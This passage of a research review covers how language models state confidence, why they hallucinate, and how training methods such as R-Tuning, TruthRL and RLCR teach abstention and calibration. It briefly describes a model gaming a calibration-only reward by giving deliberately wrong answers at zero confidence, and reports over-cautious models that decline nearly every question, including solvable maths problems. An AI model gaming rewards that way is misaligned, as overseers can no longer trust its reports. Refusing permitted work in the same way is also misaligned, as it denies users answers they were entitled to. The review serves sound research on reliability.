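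Steering the activations at the line break nevertheless changed the rating, as did replacing them with activations from another question. When the researchers replaced the line-break activations for a question with a high rating with those from a question with a low rating, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, and swaps at the next token did not have this effect. These results suggest that the model had evaluated its answer before anyone asked for a rating.

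The researchers also traced how information reaches the rating. Using a shorter prompt, they blocked the position that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. About 10 percent of the ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When they instead blocked that position from drawing directly on the line break, about 21 percent changed. Most ratings stayed the same even then, so the line break can't be the only route.

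The rating reflected more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures of token probability explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a sophisticated self-evaluation. But stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of what goes into a rating may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

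Miao and Ungar looked for that gap in three smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They trained one probe to predict how often a model solved a problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated when asked to rate a problem without solving it. Both probes worked on the Qwen model but used almost perpendicular directions in its activations (cosine similarity below 0.04). They conclude that the models have the information but fail to express it.

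Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two probes can also use different directions to read quantities that rise and fall together. When the researchers compared average activations instead of probes, the directions for confidence and accuracy were partly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26.

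That similarity dropped as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The wording of the task, not any written reasoning, must therefore have changed how the two signals were related.

### A learned style or a readout

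One view is that stated confidence is mostly a way of speaking that models pick up from text and chat training. The numbers from small models, which bunch near 100 percent, fit this view. So do the results for Miao and Ungar's Qwen model, whose base version stated an average confidence of 59 to 67 percent, depending on the dataset, while the chat version stated 88 percent. The Mistral model's average, however, hardly changed. The small Classical Chinese model also fits, because it had apparently copied its polite professions of ignorance from the old texts.

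Researchers can also change the style directly. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) found that a single direction in a model's activations controls how uncertain its wording sounds. The researchers identified it by comparing answers that sounded uncertain with ones that sounded certain, whether or not they were right. Miao and Ungar could move the base Llama model's average confidence on maths problems from 18 to 86 percent by steering this direction.

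The opposing view, that stated confidence is a partial readout of a real internal state, has stronger causal evidence. Swapping the activations at a line break carries one question's confidence over to another, which a learned manner of speaking wouldn't explain. Stated confidence also helps predict when models abstain, even after controlling for token probabilities. In larger models, it can be a better guide than repeated sampling. On one set of tasks in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the agreement between ten sampled answers. Stated confidence also did better for two of the other three models.

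The two views are compatible if a model first evaluates its answer and then uses learned habits to put that evaluation into words or numbers. A list of hedges or a rubric can easily change the second step, which is enough to improve calibration and tone. There is much less evidence that a prompt can improve the first step, except by giving the model something new to evaluate, such as a finished solution.

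Miao and Ungar improved calibration by using their probe to estimate the chance of success on each problem, then steering the model until its stated confidence matched the estimate. The Mistral model's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.03. They didn't report an AUROC, but the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate on each problem also fell, from 40 to 9 percentage points. The information was in the activations, but getting it into the model's words took a trained probe rather than an instruction.

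## How training sets the threshold and what abstention training changes

Training gives a model a default threshold for answering before anyone writes an accuracy instruction. Kalai and colleagues argue that this default is usually low because pretraining leaves a model that makes up facts it has rarely or never seen, and because the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

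False statements in the training text can cause hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if all the text were true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Given an equal mix of true statements and plausible false ones, any language model can sort them by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above a certain cutoff. A model that accepts many false statements will also write some, because it writes statements in proportion to their probability. Its error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting.

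A model can learn to tell correct spellings from misspellings well because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

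The link between the two numbers comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the share of single appearances estimates the probability that the next birthday will be new. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

The proof treats each fact as random, with one right answer and one way to write it, and assumes that later questions resemble the training text. It also assumes weak calibration, meaning that responses the model assigns high probability are about as common in its output as in the training text. Pretraining pushes models towards such calibration. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text badly. The result therefore describes models straight after pretraining and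 doesn't rule out removing hallucinations later. It also doesn't explain why models invent book and article references, since real ones usually appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models store such titles poorly.

### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but abstaining can only lower its score under right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, with 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

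On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent of the questions right and 76.8 percent wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer more often, even though o4-mini made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt asked both models for their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher.

This argument is about incentives, and the paper doesn't test it by training models for different leaderboards. GPT-5-mini also shows that a developer can release a cautious model despite these incentives. The argument explains a low threshold for answering better than it explains poor monitoring, because even a model that could judge its answers perfectly would score highest on these tests by guessing when it didn't know the answer.

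### What happens when only right answers earn a reward

*TruthRL* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on factual questions. In one version, a right answer earned 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", lost 1 point. Abstention soon fell to almost zero.

The training method samples several replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score −1, so training favors neither. If one reply is right, the abstentions and wrong answers both fall below the average and become less likely. This reward therefore never makes abstaining more likely.

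Reasoning models also abstained less than an ordinary chat model on AbstentionBench, though the models differed in other ways. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) avoided that problem by running the same models with and without written reasoning. Its questions were about features added to Minecraft after the models were trained. Without documents to consult, 8 of 13 models acknowledged significantly fewer knowledge gaps when they reasoned, and none acknowledged significantly more. The models often said that the new item didn't exist. The finding changed when the researchers counted these denials as abstentions. The comparison also tests the effect of reasoning, not of the reward used to train models to reason.

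### When "don't hallucinate" could work

If training can remove abstention, it might also teach a model to abstain on request. In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (yoavg, 2024) at first dismissed the instruction as silly but then found no reason why it couldn't work. For it to work, the model needs an internal signal that indicates when it is hallucinating and can influence its behaviour, and training must have connected the words "don't hallucinate" to that signal.

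Goldberg considers the second condition easy to meet once the first holds. Developers could include the phrase in preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. For the first condition, Goldberg cites probing studies, including the one by Slobodkin and colleagues. But their models had to notice that a passage lacked an answer, which is easier than noticing a gap in memory. Goldberg also guesses that developers have probably trained strong commercial models on this instruction because the term is so common, but gives no direct evidence.

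The argument helps explain why the same "I don't know" instruction made Llama 3 8B decline almost everything but affected Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite much less. Training may have connected those words to very different thresholds in the two models. Goldberg also suggests that a model could learn to respond to the instruction by choosing its most probable words more consistently. This would prevent some errors caused by unlucky word choices when the right answer is stored in the model, without improving its monitoring.

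### Teaching refusal by example

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to train it on examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask a model every question in a training set once. They then add "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong, and train the model on the results. The trained model adds one of these phrases to each new answer, so a user can discard the answers marked unsure.

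A single attempt is a rough test of knowledge, because a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and the method will then train it to say it is sure. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that asks each question ten times and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This version needs no reference answers to decide what the model knows, and it generally worked better.

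The R-Tuning paper measured the results with average precision, which is higher when a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. Compared with ordinary training, R-Tuning raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on subjects outside the training set from 64 to 77 on one dataset and from 67 to 77 on another. But a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 78 to 75 on the first dataset, and a 3-billion-parameter model stayed at about 25 on the second, roughly what it would get by guessing among four options.

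Average precision also rises when a model gives more right answers, so these figures don't measure resolution alone. In a more informative check, Zhang and colleagues gave the original model only the questions that the trained model had answered rather than declined, and it did well on them. The training had therefore taught the model to pick out many of the questions it could already answer.

In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) add a token meaning "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary. They train the model to shift probability from the possible answers to this token when it is uncertain. The model can then divide probability between answering and abstaining, and software can read the probability of abstaining directly.

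Training on examples can easily make a model too cautious or leave it too willing to answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by using the model's internal signals to choose the examples. In an extreme case, Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with their own version of R-Tuning, which replaced the answer with "I don't know" if all 256 attempts at a question had failed. The model then declined 91.3 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and got only 2.4 percent right, down from 83.0 percent before training.

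Much of that damage probably came from something other than learning to refuse. Ordinary training on the same questions, without "I don't know" examples, also reduced the model's score on GSM8K, to 16.3 percent. Both methods trained the model to give the reference answer directly, so it may have stopped working through the problems. If so, the R-Tuning model's uncertainty about most of the answers it could still produce was justified.

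### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* changes the reward so that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention scores zero. Under this reward, the best threshold for answering is a 0.50 chance of being right.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it answered from memory. The abstention rates and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

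| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Ordinary training on answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL abstained about equally often, but 60 percent of TruthRL's answers were right, compared with 37 percent of R-Tuning's. A stricter threshold can't explain that difference. Some of it must come from better candidate answers, because reinforcement learning improved the model's answers while ordinary training made them worse.

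The model rewarded only for right answers roughly shows how well the TruthRL model would have done if it had answered everything. On that assumption, only about 12 percent of the answers that the TruthRL model withheld would have been right. It was clearly selective, but it might have selected almost as well before training. Wei and colleagues didn't test this. One way would have been to keep only the original model's most confident answers, so that it answered the same share of questions as the TruthRL model.

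The TruthRL paper concludes that its training made the model better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. It cites a set of difficult questions on which the model abstained 84.5 percent of the time, while the other models mostly gave wrong answers. But the set was limited to questions that almost no method could answer, so a model that declined every question would have done even better.

TruthRL's training reward did set the threshold. The researchers varied the reward for abstaining while the model answered questions with the help of retrieved documents:

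| Reward for abstaining | Best threshold | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

With the highest reward, the model abstained on almost another 10 percent of the questions, but right answers fell by 6 percentage points and wrong ones by less than 4. That is still a sensible trade at a threshold of 0.75, which calls for withholding any answer with a lower chance of being right, even if it is more likely right than wrong.

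A threshold that suits the training questions may not suit others. When answering from memory, the TruthRL model was right on 70 percent of the questions it attempted from its training dataset, but on only 34 percent of those it attempted from MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. It abstained on 76 percent of MuSiQue questions, compared with 45 percent in the training dataset, but it would have scored higher on MuSiQue by declining every question. The results on GSM8K were more encouraging, as the model still got 84.6 percent of the problems right and made slightly fewer errors than before training.

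### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence as a number after each answer. Their method, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) calls reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses *q*², so if the chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

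*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right averages 0.49 points if it states 70 percent and 0.40 if it states 100 percent. When *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

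The first term is necessary because a calibration reward alone would let the model cheat by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other ways of scoring confidence leave the same loophole even with the first term. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an answer given with 50 percent confidence and a 50 percent chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score zero.

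Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer were missing. They also tested the model on six other kinds of task, including trivia and maths.

| | HotpotQA, AUROC | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other tasks, AUROC | Other tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
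| Stated confidence before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence, correctness reward only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities, correctness reward only | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With RLCR, the model's stated confidence became a useful guide to which answers were right, and the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same under both rewards, at 62 or 63 percent.

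On HotpotQA, however, the token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. RLCR may therefore have taught the model to state information that was already available. On the other tasks, RLCR's stated confidence separated them better, so the training may have added information or used a signal that token probabilities don't capture.

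Prompting the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, as in RLCR, improved its calibration only a little. Its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other tasks. Calibration was far better with the same prompt after training with a reward for honest confidence.

### Telling a new threshold from better judgement

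Training could raise the threshold, improve the link between an internal signal and the model's words, or improve the signal itself. These changes should have different effects on the same questions, provided that the model's answers stay the same:

| What training changed | A probe's AUROC | Stated confidence's AUROC | Accuracy at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold | Same | Same | Same |
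| The link from signal to words | Same | Higher | Higher |
| The signal | Higher | Higher if the link works | Higher if the link works |

Researchers also need to test unfamiliar subjects, because a model could learn to decline certain topics instead of judging its own answers.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared four families of small open models before and after preference training. The training made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, widening the gap between their confidence and their accuracy by 9 percentage points, although accuracy hardly changed. Once Moon rescaled the probabilities, AUROC had changed by no more than 0.016 in any family, so the models' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

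*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar difference between a probe and stated confidence in a model that predicts events. The two had almost the same AUROC, 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe's calibration error was 0.044 and the stated confidence's was 0.093. Correcting that model's stated confidence would improve the numbers readers see, but wouldn't help them choose which forecasts to discard.

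Training can also teach a model to state a probe's estimates as its own confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) had a reasoning model answer questions and state its confidence, then replaced each stated confidence with an estimate from a probe on the model's activations. It trained the base model of the same family on the edited replies. For Qwen3 14B, calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar tasks and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones. The method therefore targets the link between a model's internal signal and its stated confidence.

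Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined a model's internals before and after confidence training. The reward is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, but the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8 percent confidence for every answer would have scored 0.230, so the trained model's ratings carried information about which answers were right.

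The researchers then read off which confidence digits the model was moving towards at each layer. Before training, the model ended with high confidence in both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, it ended with low confidence in many of the wrong ones, and the change came mainly in the late layers. The overall structure of the activations barely changed. Guo and colleagues conclude that the signal already existed and that training improved its translation into words. This fits the evidence, but a small but important change could leave the activations looking similar, and the analysis doesn't compare one probe's AUROC before and after training.

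They also trained a model to write a marker for "uncertain" while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and scored zero with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 57 percent. After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38 to 59 percent. This training changed the late layers much more than confidence training did, so the two methods may work differently. Accuracy also rose from 18 to 29 percent, probably in part because the share of replies that ended with a proper answer line rose from 59 to almost 100 percent.

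*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applied the same probing procedure to a model for images and text before and after further training on answering. With the same small allowed loss of correct answers, correct abstention fell from 81 to 74 percent. According to the paper, the drop could come from a change in how the signal ranks questions, a change in calibration, or the reuse of training data.

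### Whether the new behaviour carries over

Supervised training can improve a model's calibration on unfamiliar tasks while making its confidence a worse guide to which answers are right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to state a confidence halfway between its success rate on a question and the result of the particular answer, counted as 100 percent if right and 0 percent if wrong. If the model solved a problem in 60 percent of attempts, they labelled its right answers 80 percent and its wrong ones 30 percent. On maths, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.72 to 0.80. On general questions, which were not part of the training, the model became less overconfident and its calibration error fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also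 fell, from 0.66 to 0.61.

Reinforcement learning with the RLCR reward did better on both kinds of question, raising AUROC to 0.82 on maths and 0.69 on general questions. A reward for correctness alone left AUROC almost unchanged. Yet when Wang and colleagues tracked an RLCR run, AUROC did not increase as calibration error fell. They don't explain how this fits with the better test results.

The reward might have trouble teaching low confidence because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces. Before training, fewer than 5 percent of the model's replies stated a confidence below 50 percent, so it had few chances to learn that a low number can be rewarded. Supervised training followed by RLCR gave a higher AUROC than either method alone, at 0.86 on maths and 0.71 on general questions.

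A threshold often transfers to new data worse than the signal it applies to. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes a probe trained to recognize when a question didn't provide enough information. On a different dataset, it caught only 8 percent of such questions. A probe trained on another dataset rejected 70 to 91 percent of answerable questions. But with a larger model, the first kind of probe still ranked the unfamiliar questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93, so resetting its cutoff could have fixed much of the problem, at least for that model.

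Moon tested whether training could teach a model to use whatever threshold the prompt stated. OLMo 3 7B was trained on about 2,300 trivia questions to decide when to answer at thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. It then answered 31 percent of new questions at the 50 percent threshold, but only 17 percent at a more lenient threshold of 30 percent, which it hadn't seen in training. When trained on four thresholds instead of two, it answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should. It answered 64 percent at a threshold of 30 percent, 27 percent at 50 and 5 percent at 75.

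The learned caution was still fragile. At a threshold of 75 percent, the first model answered 1 percent of the questions, but when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93 percent. The model trained on four thresholds also answered 93 percent. In Goldberg's terms, training had connected the instruction to abstaining, but an unrelated sentence broke the connection. Further training can also weaken abstention, according to research summarized in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

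Moon also tried to train the same model to state its confidence. In two of three attempts, the model learned to state 29 percent for almost every answer. This reduced its overconfidence but made the number useless for choosing between answers.

A model that declines the right questions may have learned only which questions are hard in general. To check this, Moon trained another copy of OLMo 3 on labels that showed what a different model knew. This copy chose which questions to decline about as well as the one trained on OLMo 3's own labels, so the training apparently taught it about difficulty in general. With Qwen2.5 7B, the model's own labels worked slightly better than another model's, which suggests the model learned something about its own knowledge. The Qwen result comes from one training run and 500 questions.
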